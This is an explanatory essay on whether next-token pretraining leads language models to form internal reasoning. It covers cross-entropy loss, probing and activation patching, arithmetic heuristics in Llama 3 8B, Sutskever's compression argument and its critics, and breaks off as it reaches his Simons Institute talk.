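# Does next-token pretraining force language models to develop internal reasoning?

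## How next-token training works and what counts as reasoning inside a model

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, that takes in text and returns probabilities for what comes next. Developers train it by running an enormous amount of existing text through it and adjusting the weights to improve those probabilities. These models now underlie chatbots and coding assistants, and they solve problems that people solve by reasoning. People disagree about how much of that ability comes from the prediction task itself. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argues that predicting text well enough requires representing the process that produced it, including human reasoning. Critics reply that models can often predict text more easily by using memorised text and partial shortcuts. Both claims depend on what the training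 measures and what counts as reasoning inside a network.

### Tokens, probabilities and the loss

A language model reads and predicts text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. A program called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with an integer from a fixed vocabulary. In Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, every whole number up to 1,000 has its own token, so "226 − 68 =" becomes four tokens. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) uses this question as its running example. It is a useful example here because a network could reach the answer, 158, in several quite different ways.

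At each position the model returns one probability for every token in the vocabulary, and these sum to 1. The correct answers cost nothing to collect. As Boué (2025), in *Deep learning for pedestrians*, sets out, the target is the input text shifted by one place, so a text of n tokens supplies n − 1 scored predictions. The score is the cross-entropy loss, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

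loss = −(1/N) · Σ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here N is the number of scored predictions and xₜ is the token at place t. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A probability of 0.5 on the right token costs 1 bit, a probability of 0.01 costs 6.6 bits, and certainty costs nothing; a model that made those first two predictions in a row would average 3.8 bits. The wrong tokens do not appear in the formula at all. They matter because the probabilities must sum to 1, so that, as Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, point out, raising the share of the right token pushes the others down. (The loss is also the length of a code for the text, a link that *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) derives from Shannon's coding theorem.)

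No model can bring the loss on fresh text to zero, because writers are not fully predictable. The expected loss splits into two parts:

expected loss = H(P) + KL(P‖Q)

H(P) is the entropy of the text given what came before, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P‖Q) is the extra loss a model has because its probabilities Q differ from the true ones, P. Suppose that half of all writers continue some sentence with "yes" and half with "no". A perfect predictor gives each word a probability of 0.5 and has an average loss of 1 bit, which is the entropy. A model that gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1 has an average loss of 1.74 bits, of which 0.74 is the KL divergence.

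The floor varies greatly by type of text. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) puts arithmetic at one end, where the input fixes the output and the entropy is zero, and creative writing at the other. Practically all of a model's loss after "226 − 68 =" is therefore excess above the floor. Nobody knows the floor for text as a whole. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) uses the lowest average loss among the models it compares, about 0.71 bits per byte, as an upper bound on the floor for its own collection of texts. The floor also depends on how much of the earlier text the model is given, as *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025) makes explicit in its version of the split between floor and excess.

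Two limits of this measure matter for the dispute. First, the entropy is a floor on the loss only for fresh text. A model can score below it on passages that recur in the training data by memorizing them. Second, the loss is an average over all the text, and subtraction problems are a tiny share of that text, so a model can have an excellent loss and still subtract badly. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that the total loss can fall smoothly while individual abilities appear abruptly.

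### What happens in one pass, and what later training adds

The formula doesn't specify how a model computes its probabilities. Nearly all current language models do this with a network called a transformer, which turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The numbers at any stage are the model's activations, and the information they carry is its internal representation of the text. Each layer updates the list at each position by adding the results of two steps. First, attention brings in information from earlier positions but not later ones. Then a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes the list at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

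A language model produces each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers, so any intermediate steps needed to compute that token must fit within those layers. In Llama 3 8B, Nikankin and colleagues found that a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator of an arithmetic problem to the position of the equals sign, where MLPs in the second half of the network raise the probability of the answer, 158.

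Writing out intermediate steps loosens that limit. To produce longer text, the software picks a token, appends it and runs the network again, so a model can first write "226 − 60 = 166" and then "166 − 8 = 158". Reasoning steps written out before the answer are called a chain of thought. Every later pass can use the 166 because it is in the text, whereas reasoning inside a single pass is not written down. Recent methods blur this distinction. *Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes methods that feed lists of numbers back into the model in place of words, and introduces its own method, which moves the intermediate computation into fixed blocks of working memory. But a written chain still consists of single passes, so the more basic question is what next-token training puts into one pass.

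Developers also train models in stages. In pretraining, the model only predicts the next token of existing text, and the result is called a base model. Post-training then uses instructions, preferences or graded problems, often through reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. Wu and colleagues, most of them at Tencent, describe a typical sequence of 500 billion tokens of mainly general text, then 100 billion tokens of "mid-training" text with a much larger share of reasoning material, then reinforcement learning on mathematics. Because a chatbot has gone through all of these stages, its success on a hard problem is weak evidence about next-token prediction, and a base model's performance is better evidence.

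### Three tests for a reasoning-like representation

Anyone who learned column subtraction at school would compute 226 − 68 starting with the units. Since 6 is less than 8, they borrow ten and get 16 − 8 = 8. The borrow leaves 1 in the tens column, which is less than 6, so they borrow again and get 11 − 6 = 5. One hundred remains, so the answer is 158. The borrow for the units column is an intermediate result. The answer depends on it, but it appears in neither the question nor the answer.

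A reasoning-like representation is an intermediate result that passes three tests: it is present in the model's activations, it has a causal effect on the answer, and the procedure that computes it also works on inputs the model has not seen.

Researchers test whether a model's activations contain a piece of information by training a simple classifier, called a probe, on them. For subtraction, they would run thousands of problems through the model, record the activations at some layer, and train the probe to predict whether the units column needs a borrow. High accuracy on new examples shows that the activations contain this information, but not that later layers use it. Barez and colleagues warn that the information may be left over from earlier processing, that the probe may have learned something merely correlated with the borrow, or that a flexible probe may be computing the answer itself.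 For example, a probe that can extract the 6 and the 8 can compare them on its own. One safeguard is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the original probe's. This reveals when a probe is too powerful, but not whether the model uses the information.

To show causation, someone has to change the activations and watch the output. This is an intervention, and it comes in two main forms. Amnesic probing removes the direction w that a probe relies on from the activation vector h,

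h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

and measures how far performance drops. Activation patching copies activations from one prompt into the run of another. In the borrow example the hypothesis makes a sharp prediction: cancel the borrow out of the units column, leave everything else alone, and the model should answer 168. A specific wrong answer predicted in advance is worth far more than a general loss of accuracy, which almost any damage to a network will produce.

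Information that a probe can read from a model's activations does not always affect the model's output. In vision models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that probes read the count accurately from certain positions in the final layer, yet patching those positions no longer changed the prediction. In the middle layers, patching flipped the answer at positions where probes recovered little. In a language model that judges factual statements, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) finds that removing features that mattered to both a probe and the model's output flipped the output much more often than removing an equal number that mattered only to the probe. However, a failed intervention doesn't prove that the model ignores the information, because the network may also hold it elsewhere.

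Nikankin and colleagues patched activations from prompts such as "21 + 17 =" into the run for "226 − 68 =" and measured how much probability moved from the right answer to the other prompt's answer. The components they identified this way accounted for 96% of the model's performance on such prompts. They could also read the answer with probes at the last position from about layer 16 onwards. These results show where in the model the answer comes from, but not yet how the model computes it.

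Generalisation is harder to test than it looks, for a reason the philosopher Saul Kripke described in 1982. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Their answers fit addition, but they equally fit a rule called "quus", which agrees with addition below 57 and gives 5 for everything else. We can't tell from those answers whether the rule they follow gives 125 or 5 for 68 + 57. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies this argument to language models, and shows that models trained on addition are almost always right on numbers of the lengths they trained on, but their accuracy collapses on longer ones. Kripke's argument applies to people too, so it doesn't count against machines in particular. It does show that a test on unseen examples should specify how far they are from the training data. For a model trained on three-digit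 sums, a new three-digit sum is a weak test and a thirty-digit sum is a much stronger one. Even then, failing at thirty digits doesn't prove that the model lacks the rule, since someone who knows how to add can still make a mistake in a long sum.

### From recall to procedure

Many mechanisms are possible between repeating a string and carrying out subtraction. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that language models use a hierarchy of mechanisms, and that we can infer little from the training objective about which of them handles a given task.

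Verbatim recall is the lowest level. The model reproduces the characters "226 − 68 = 158" because they occurred in the training text, and it can't answer if the question is worded differently. The extreme case is "Blockhead", the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that passes for intelligent by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. A stored fact is a little better because it survives rewording ("what is 68 less than 226?"), but it still covers only one pair of numbers. Both are memorisation, because they store something about particular examples instead of a rule that covers them. Memorising subtractions is feasible for small numbers but much harder for large ones. Whole numbers up to 1,000 give about half a million subtractions with a non-negative answer, and numbers up to a million give about half a trillion.

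A model can also rely on heuristics, partial rules that work on many inputs but aren't the general procedure. Nikankin and colleagues found such rules in individual MLP neurons. One neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180 and slightly raises the probability of answers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns in the numbers, and for "226 − 68 =" their combined effect favours 158. The researchers could match 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to a recognisable pattern, and concluded that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised answers. "The answer is somewhere between 150 and 180" is an intermediate result, it affects the output, and it can apply to pairs the model never saw. A bag of heuristics is therefore hard to fit into any clean definition of reasoning, because it passes the three tests in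 a weak form but lacks a chain of steps that would carry over to numbers of any length.

That chain is the general procedure, at the top of the range, and even recent commercial models fall short of it when they answer directly. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models from 2025 to add pairs of numbers of up to 100 digits and to write just the answer. As the numbers grew, accuracy fell well below 100% for every model that could not run code. In most of the mistakes, the model either misaligned the two numbers or got a carry wrong where a column added up to exactly 9 or 10. Together these account for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The carry errors are roughly independent of one another, so a 2% chance of error at each risky column, for example, leaves an 82% chance of a correct sum after ten such columns. That looks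 more like a roughly correct procedure carried out unreliably than like a table of answers. But these models had all been through post-training and wrote their answers over many passes, so the result is weak evidence about what pretraining alone teaches a model.

A model can be at more than one point on the range, even for a single task. *Reason to Rote* (2025) describes small language models trained on four-digit addition problems, some of which had wrong answers. The models memorised the wrong answers, but their mechanism for adding correctly was still active when they gave those answers.

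### What "forces" could mean

"Next-token prediction forces models to reason" can mean that training must produce reasoning, tends to produce it, or merely allows it, and people who argue about the claim often defend different versions.

The boldest claim is necessity, which holds that every model with a low enough loss, however it was built, must contain reasoning-like representations. Only a proof could establish this, and a single counterexample refutes it. Blockhead is a counterexample unless the size of its lookup table is limited. Results on small networks also count against the related idea that good performance determines a network's internal representations. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows that deep linear networks can compute the same function with very different internal representations. It also changes the hidden-layer representations of an image classifier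 without changing its answers on the training set. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026), pairs of networks with different training histories reached matching accuracy in 16 of 20 cases, yet their internal representations still differed measurably. Neither study concerns language models, and neither shows that a network can work without any intermediate results.

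The claim that training tends to produce reasoning-like representations is about gradient descent, which sets the weights in small steps that each reduce the loss. If low-loss models without such representations exist, training might reach them rarely or all the time. Only studying trained models can settle this, and it matters when in training they are examined. Barez and colleagues report that networks learn simple statistics of the text, such as which short sequences are common, before anything more complex, and that a general mechanism can grow alongside memorised answers for a while before it takes over. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) goes further, claiming that the demand for accurate prediction can organise activations into something that functions like a computation procedure. Part of its evidence is a probe, a classifier that reads the correct digit from several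 layers as training goes on. A probe shows that the layers encode the digit, but not whether the model uses it.

On the weakest reading, training permits such representations, and the data, the architecture or later training determines whether they appear. Even this modest claim needs an example of a trained model that has them. Transformers can in principle run any computable procedure, but as Barman and colleagues remark, this does not show that they can learn one from data.

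The same finding can therefore be strong evidence for one claim and almost none for another. Finding a borrow that passes all three tests in one base model would prove permission, but it would be only slight evidence for tendency and no evidence for necessity. Finding one low-loss model that subtracts by looking up answers in a table would disprove necessity without disproving the other two claims. Assessing tendency requires knowing how often each outcome occurs across many models, tasks and points in training.

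## Sutskever's argument and the memorisation objection

Sutskever dates his argument to the first months of OpenAI. In a 2023 interview with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, he recalled that the company began with two big ideas, reinforcement learning and "unsupervised learning through compression" (Thompson's transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023). The second especially excited him. Unsupervised learning means learning from unlabelled data, and by his account nobody in 2016 had any idea how to make it work. He believed that a network which compresses data really well "must extract all the hidden secrets which exist in it". Predicting the next token is a form of compression, because a token to which the model assigns high probability takes few bits to encode. Sutskever gave this account seven years later, when he already knew that the idea had worked.

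### The sentiment neuron

An early result in its favour came in April 2017. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews to predict the next byte, roughly the next character. The network was an LSTM, an older design than the transformer. An LSTM processes text in order and keeps a running summary of it in a fixed set of numbers, 4,096 in this case. The training data had no labels showing which reviews were favourable.

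The researchers then fitted a simple classifier to those numbers, using labelled film reviews, and noticed that it relied on very few of them. On reviews from the film website IMDb, one number alone separated favourable from unfavourable reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 together. The network wrote praise when the researchers held that number at a positive value and complaints when they held it at a negative value, though some of the complaints included a kind sentence.

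So the information was present, affected the output, and carried over to reviews from another website, but it carried over less well to less similar text. On Yelp's reviews of local businesses, the full set of numbers gave 95.22% accuracy, slightly worse than the 95.64% of a linear classifier using only common words and short phrases. It did poorly on a test of how closely two sentences match in meaning, using sentences from descriptions of images and videos. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) nevertheless proposes that the effect is a general property of certain large networks trained to predict what comes next, though it notes that the model performs worse as the text becomes less like reviews.

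A reviewer's opinion of the product is a hidden cause of the words in the review, and knowing it helps to predict them throughout. The result is therefore good early evidence that training on prediction can lead a model to represent a hidden cause of text. It is much weaker evidence about reasoning, because a reviewer's opinion is not an intermediate step in solving a problem.

### The argument of 2023

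Sutskever made the broader case in two interviews in March 2023. He spoke to Huang the day after OpenAI launched GPT-4 (NVIDIA, *AI Opener*, 2023). He said that a network that predicts the next word has to learn "some representation of the process that produced the text" to compress the text's statistical correlations well, though it may seem to learn only the correlations. He called the text a projection of the world, and said that the network learns from it about people's hopes, motivations and interactions.

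He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel much the same thing. Patel had suggested that a model trained to predict human text could match people but not surpass them. Sutskever replied that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that led to it, including the thoughts and feelings behind what people do. He argued that a model that understood people this well could also guess how an imaginary person with a far more capable mind would behave.

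Sutskever gave this argument in conversation and did not set it out formally. Written as premises, it goes roughly like this:

1. About the text: what people write depends on events in the world and on what the writers were thinking, including their reasoning.
2. About the ideal predictor: a predictor with the lowest possible loss on fresh text uses everything in the earlier text that bears on the next token.
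3. About the ideal predictor: for some tokens, this requires representing the process that produced them, and sometimes that process was a piece of reasoning.
4. About training: gradient descent on real text brings networks of a practical size close enough to the ideal predictor for them to acquire such representations.

The conclusion is that a network trained on next-token prediction will contain representations of reasoning.

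Premise 1 is hard to dispute. Premise 2 follows from the split of the loss into a floor and an excess, since a predictor that ignores relevant information has an excess above zero. Premise 3 is a claim about necessity, and a giant lookup table is a problem for it. Premise 4 is a claim about what training tends to do, so no argument about ideal predictors can establish it. Sutskever supported it with the sentiment neuron and the success of the GPT models. In a talk at the Simons Institute later in 2023, he tried to formalise the link between compression and learning mathematically (see the next section).

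### What the culprit's name is worth

To explain why better prediction should bring more understanding, Sutskever asked Huang to imagine a detective novel with a complicated plot and many characters. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and announces that he will reveal who committed the crime. The model has to predict the word that follows "that person's name is".

Suppose the novel has ten suspects. A model that has not worked out who the murderer is gives each a probability of 0.1, so its loss on the name is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. A model that identifies the murderer with certainty has zero loss on the name. If the novel has 100,000 tokens and the average loss is 3 bits per token (an assumed figure), the total loss is about 300,000 bits. Solving the murder reduces that total by about 0.001%.

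A model can get some of the saving without solving the case. Suppose it has learned from other novels that the culprit is rarely the most obvious suspect, and this raises the probability it gives the right name from 0.1 to 0.3. That saves 1.6 bits, nearly half of what the full solution saves, using a heuristic about the genre and almost none of the clues.

The natural reply is that the skill needed to predict the last word also helps to predict many others. Sutskever told Huang that as a model gets better at predicting all the different words, its understanding of the text keeps increasing. Keeping track of who was in the library at nine o'clock, or who is lying, helps to predict dialogue throughout the book. If this saves 0.01 bits a token on average, it saves 1,000 bits over the novel, about 300 times as many as predicting the culprit's name would save. The same skill should help with court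 reports and news stories too. Training combines small adjustments from a huge number of tokens, so a skill that helps slightly in millions of places can shape the weights far more than one name can.

This reply works better for some parts of the skill than for others. Keeping track of people and what they know helps on many pages, but combining the clues into a solution, which is the part most like reasoning, helps much less often.

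The example itself is also flawed, because a published novel usually has reviews and plot summaries, and some of these may be in the training data. If one of them names the murderer, the model can store the fact and reduce its loss by the full 3.3 bits without using any clues. For that book, the stored fact predicts the name even better than reasoning would, since a good detective would still have some doubt before the last page. Naming the culprit in a famous novel is therefore very weak evidence that a model reasons. A fair test needs a novel whose ending appears nowhere in the training data. A later section covers measurements of how often models rely on stored text in practice.

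### Thinking out loud

Sutskever offered the detective novel as an example of understanding. Huang brought up reasoning, saying that naming the murderer takes a fair amount of it, and asked how a network could learn it. Sutskever's answer was more cautious than his example. He said that reasoning isn't a very well-defined concept and that in these models it had not yet reached the level of some other abilities. He thought continuing with the same methods was fairly likely to improve it, but said it remained to be seen how far the basic network would go.

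Patel told him more bluntly that the models seemed bad at multi-step reasoning. Sutskever conceded that they were bad at it "when they are not allowed to think out loud", but said they were quite good at it when they were allowed to. He expected better base models and special training to help. Patel also asked about scaling laws, which describe how the loss falls as developers use larger models and more data. Sutskever replied that these laws describe prediction accuracy, and that connecting accuracy to reasoning was "a whole separate challenge". He believed there was a link, but a complicated one.

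Sutskever's concession matters because the detective novel tests silent reasoning. The name comes straight after "that person's name is", so the model can't write notes before predicting it. It has one forward pass, plus whatever it computed in earlier passes while reading the clues. Pretraining scores the model on this kind of prediction, and Sutskever was saying that the models of 2023 did it badly when it took several steps. Pretraining may still partly explain why they did better when they wrote out their steps, since textbooks and forum answers contain worked steps that a model can learn to continue. But a model that writes good reasoning steps doesn't necessarily carry out the same steps within a single pass.

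### A blurry copy of the web

A month before these interviews, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang published a much less flattering account of what compression produces. JPEG is a photo format that saves space by discarding fine detail, so the picture on the screen only approximates the original. Chiang compares ChatGPT to a JPEG of an enormous amount of information, according to the summary of his New Yorker essay in Willison (2023), *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, which shares the essay's title. The details are gone, and the model fills the gaps with grammatical text. It does this so well that people find it entertaining, as if they had discovered a blur tool that works on paragraphs instead of photos.

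Sutskever mentioned Chiang's essay to Huang as a sign that people were starting to see GPT models as compressors. So he and Chiang agree that the models compress their training data, but Chiang thinks the result is an approximate copy of the text, while Sutskever thinks it is a representation of whatever produced the text.

Computational Complexity's *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), a blog post replying to Chiang, offers a comparison closer to Sutskever's view. It treats everything people have written as one random example of what they could have written. In this comparison, training removes the randomness, as a factory removes water from orange juice to make concentrate, and generating text adds randomness back. On this account, the details of particular texts are mostly randomness, so little is lost when training removes them.

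Kyunghyun Cho, in *Are JPEG and LM similar to each other?*, accepts that language models and JPEGs are both forms of lossy compression, which discards some information. But he argues that this loss makes generalisation possible, since a model that doesn't copy its training data exactly gives some probability to text it has never seen. Such generalisation is often what people want from a language model, though it is usually unwelcome in a photograph. Cho thinks the more important question is which ingredients of language models make their generalisation useful.

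That is a better question than whether the copy is blurry, because the same text can be compressed in very different ways. For example, a program could compress a list of the half a million subtractions between whole numbers up to 1,000 by storing only some of the answers and guessing the rest, which would fit Chiang's description. A few lines of code that carry out subtraction would take far less space and get every answer right, including answers missing from the list. But no short rule gives the address of every dentist in a city, so a compressor has to store each address or lose it. The text of the web contains both kinds of material, and the comparison with JPEG doesn't show how a trained network treats material that follows a short rule, as subtraction does.

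### Predicting people is harder than imitating them

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, strengthens the case for Sutskever's side. He argues that predicting what someone will write is often harder than writing it, in response to the idea that a model trained on human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it. Anyone can type a made-up word, for example, but guessing which word a particular person will make up takes detailed knowledge of that person. A predictor also has to work out which mistakes people will make, even though people make them without trying. Some of the text took hours or days to write, but the model has only a fixed number of layers in which to predict each token. Yudkowsky credits Sutskever with the compact version of the argument, that learning to predict text is learning to predict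 the causal processes of which the text is a shadow.

Yudkowsky's most extreme example is a web page that lists the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. An ideal predictor would factor the product. If the primes have 100 digits each, a model that guesses among all primes of that length has a loss of about 324 bits on the first one, roughly a hundred times the reduction it could get by solving the murder. Yet he says that GPT models obviously won't succeed at factoring when the primes are of any significant size. The example supports his claim that the task isn't capped at human ability. It also gives a reason for caution about premise 4, because the models don't learn to factor even though doing so would greatly reduce their loss.

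One commenter on the post, on the forum LessWrong, made this point, writing that what a loss function would reward "in principle tells you very little about what the system will do". Another saw no reason to think that existing kinds of network could ever predict so well, given realistic limits on their size and training data. Yudkowsky answered that he was only rebutting the claim that imitating human text can't produce abilities beyond those of humans. His post therefore strengthens the argument about the ideal predictor but doesn't help answer the question about training.

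It also complicates the idea that a model would reason as people do. Yudkowsky compares a predictor to an actress who plays someone so well that she makes that person's mistakes on stage, though she makes them for different reasons and may not be prone to them herself. He concludes that it would be surprising if GPT models ended up thinking the way humans do. A model could therefore predict the conclusion of someone's reasoning through a quite different process. That process could still include reasoning-like representations, because the three tests do not require the model's intermediate results to match the person's.

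*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky's later book with Nate Soares, gives a better example than the detective novel. A student asks a physics professor a question, and the professor thinks in silence before answering. If a model can predict an answer that has never appeared before, the page argues, it must be able to reason about physics at least as well as the professor. Requiring the answer to be new avoids the plot summary problem. However, the argument is conditional, and the example gives no evidence that any model can make such a prediction. The page also claims that rote memorisation is of limited use to a predictor in a complicated world, but offers no measurement to support this.

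People sometimes dismiss the idea that language models reason by saying that they are just next-token predictors. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* replies that the phrase describes the model's task, and that people can be described at the same level as predictors of their next sensation. This is a fair answer to the dismissal, but it also means that we can't tell from the task alone whether a model reasons.

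### Karpathy's objection

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, who had worked at OpenAI and on Tesla's self-driving software, gave Patel a different version of the memorisation objection. According to Global Advisors, a consultancy that wrote about the interview, he is concerned that language models have become so good at memorising that it may be limiting their intelligence. Karpathy would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep what he calls a cognitive core, which still "contains the algorithms" and strategies for solving problems.

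Memorised knowledge might hinder the development of reasoning, and one possible reason is the way the loss works. Once a model recalls the murderer's name with near certainty, its loss on that token is close to zero, so further training on the token does almost nothing to teach it to solve the case. A model that has memorised more has fewer tokens left on which reasoning would noticeably lower its loss.

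Karpathy sounds like Chiang, but he concedes much more to Sutskever. If a model were only a blurry copy of its training text, removing the memorised knowledge would leave very little. His proposal to remove it makes most sense if training has produced, or could produce, some general procedures alongside the stored facts. His complaint is mainly that the two are mixed together. This is compatible with the claim that next-token prediction tends to produce reasoning-like representations, but it casts doubt on how often a model will use them when it could recall an answer instead.

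### Sutskever in 2025

A month later Sutskever, by then running his own company, SSI, seemed to side with the critics. In an interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this a very fundamental problem. This can look like a retraction, because he is the person best known for arguing that prediction leads to understanding.

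Much of what Sutskever said in that part of the interview was about reinforcement learning. He was puzzled that models could do so well on hard tests and yet, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second bug and then bring back the first. One of his explanations was that companies design their reinforcement learning with the tests in mind. He compared the models to a student who becomes one of the best competitive programmers after 10,000 hours of practice, and said he would expect a student who did well after 100 hours to have the better career. These remarks are about what later training does to a model, so they are weak evidence about pretraining.

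As in 2023, he described pretraining data as the whole world projected by people onto text. But he was more modest about what a model gets from the data, saying that pretraining "tries to capture" that world using a huge amount of text. He said that it is very hard to understand how a model relies on its pretraining data, and that a model might make a mistake because something happens to have less support in the data. By contrast, he said, a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of that data and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and doesn't make the mistakes that models make.

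None of this contradicts premises 1 to 3, which concern the text and an ideal predictor, but it does limit premise 4. In 2023 Sutskever told Huang that a model's picture of the world becomes more accurate as its predictions improve. But if a model fails wherever the data are thin, it can predict well on average and still have large gaps in that picture. We would also expect such failures from a model that relies on stored facts and narrow heuristics, since a general procedure should carry over to cases that are rare in the data.

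In these remarks Sutskever was comparing models with people, not claiming that models only memorise. A network could contain reasoning-like representations and still need far more examples than a person to form them. He had also been cautious about reasoning in 2023, when he called its link with prediction accuracy complicated. His expectations of scale had changed more clearly, as he no longer believed that a hundredfold increase would transform everything. He suspected that people learn by some principle that current training lacks, and said that he had opinions about what it was but couldn't discuss them freely.

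## What compression theory implies about rules and lookup

Sutskever argues that a good predictor must represent whatever produced the text, and his argument depends on treating prediction as compression. Compression theory, which is much older than large language models, offers a way to work out when a rule describes data in fewer bits than a list of answers does, and for some data the list takes fewer.

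### From predictions to file sizes

Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that an ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a message of probability p. Arithmetic coding comes within about two bits of that ideal for a whole text. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates arithmetic coding with the letters "AIXI". The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and gives each possible letter a share equal to its predicted probability. The model gives A a probability of 0.45, so after the first letter the interval runs from 0 to 0.45. It then gives I a probability of 0.6, which narrows the interval to 0.09 to 0.36. After four letters the encoder sends a short binary code, here 0101010, that identifies part of the final interval. A receiver with the same model can divide the interval the same way and recover the letters.

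Each step multiplies the width of the interval by p, the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Identifying an interval of width w takes about −log₂ w bits, so the file's length in bits is about the sum of −log₂ p over all the tokens, which is the model's total loss. At 3 bits a token, the detective novel of 100,000 tokens becomes a file of about 37 kilobytes. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) says that the compression depends almost entirely on the quality of the model's predictions.

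Conversely, any compressor can serve as a predictor. If adding one letter would make the compressed file 2 bits longer and adding a different one instead would make it 5 bits longer, their implied probabilities are 1/4 and 1/32. Delétang and colleagues used gzip, an ordinary file-compression program, to fill in the missing halves of photographs, with very noisy results. Gzip replaces repeated strings with references to earlier copies, which is a kind of lookup, and it shrinks a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 32.3% of its original size. Compression alone is therefore not evidence of reasoning, so the argument has to be about how much compression lookup can achieve.

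### The price of a rule and the price of a list

The natural limit on compression is the Kolmogorov complexity of the data, K(x), the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then stops. The digits of π look random, but a short program can generate any number of them. Most strings have no such program, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses this counting argument to show that fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by 10 bits or more. Changing the programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant that doesn't depend on x. No algorithm can compute K(x) for every x.

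For data that mix pattern and noise, a more practical measure is the two-part code:

total length = length of the model + length of the data given the model

The second part is the model's total loss. A more elaborate model shortens the two parts combined only if it cuts the loss by more bits than it adds to the first part.

There are a million pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 999, and their sums have 1,999 possible values. A table that lists the sums in order needs about 11 bits for each, or 11 million bits in total. A program that adds the numbers needs perhaps a few hundred bits in a language like Python, so when the data includes all million pairs, the program is much shorter than the table.

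With only 500 pairs in the data, the table takes about 5,500 bits, and whether the rule is shorter depends on how it is encoded. Python has addition built in, so the program is still shorter than the table. A neural network has to build addition out of weights. If that takes 1,000 weights of 16 bits each, the rule takes 16,000 bits and the table is much shorter. When there are few examples, the constant omitted from the theory can therefore determine whether the rule or the table is shorter.

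A partial rule often beats both. Suppose that 2,000 bits of model are enough to narrow each answer down to ten equally likely candidates, which leaves 3.3 bits to pay for every sum. At these assumed prices, the total lengths in bits are:

| Different sums in the data | Table of answers | Partial rule | Full addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5,500 | 3,700 | 16,000 |
| 5,000 | 55,000 | 18,600 | 16,000 |
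| 1,000,000 | 11,000,000 | 3,300,000 | 16,000 |

The partial rule gives the shortest description from about 260 sums to about 4,200. The numbers are invented, but a similar intermediate range appears whenever a heuristic is shorter to describe than the full procedure and removes much of the uncertainty. A model like the one Nikankin and colleagues studied, whose neurons each favour a range of answers, could therefore be compressing its data quite well.

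Suppose the data also includes a directory of 10,000 random seven-digit phone numbers. Each number takes about 23 bits, and no rule can reduce this. If a number occurs only once, storing it in the model saves nothing, because the 23 bits move from one part of the code to the other. If it occurs five times, storing it takes 23 bits once and saves about 116, minus a little for recording whose number it is. The shortest description of the combined data contains an addition program and a list of the phone numbers that recur.

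The break-even condition for a rule is

r < n × b

where r is the length of the rule, n is the number of different examples it covers, and b is the number of bits it saves on each compared with a table. If the rule has exceptions, their cost goes on the left. Repeated examples don't count towards n, because a table stores each answer only once. Variety in the data therefore favours rules, while repetition makes it worthwhile to store facts.

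In *Understanding the Behaviors of LLMs*, a set of lecture slides from Tsinghua University, Li models text as the product of a small set of syntax rules and a large, growing body of facts, a few very common and most rare. In this model, one part of the loss comes from pure randomness, one from learning the syntax, and one from learning the facts. The last part falls slowly as the data grow. A language model of limited size does best to store the common facts first. On this account, we should expect a language model to contain both rules and many stored facts.

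### The Simons Institute talk

Sutskever gave his version of the theory in August 2023, in a talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley called *An Observation on Generalization*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning*, he returned to his idea from 2016 because he couldn't discuss OpenAI's current work. He began by noting that supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, has a mathematical guarantee that a model will do well on new examples of the same kind if it fits many more examples than it has adjustable parts. Unsupervised learning has no such guarantee, because the developer trains on one task, such as predicting text, and cares about another.

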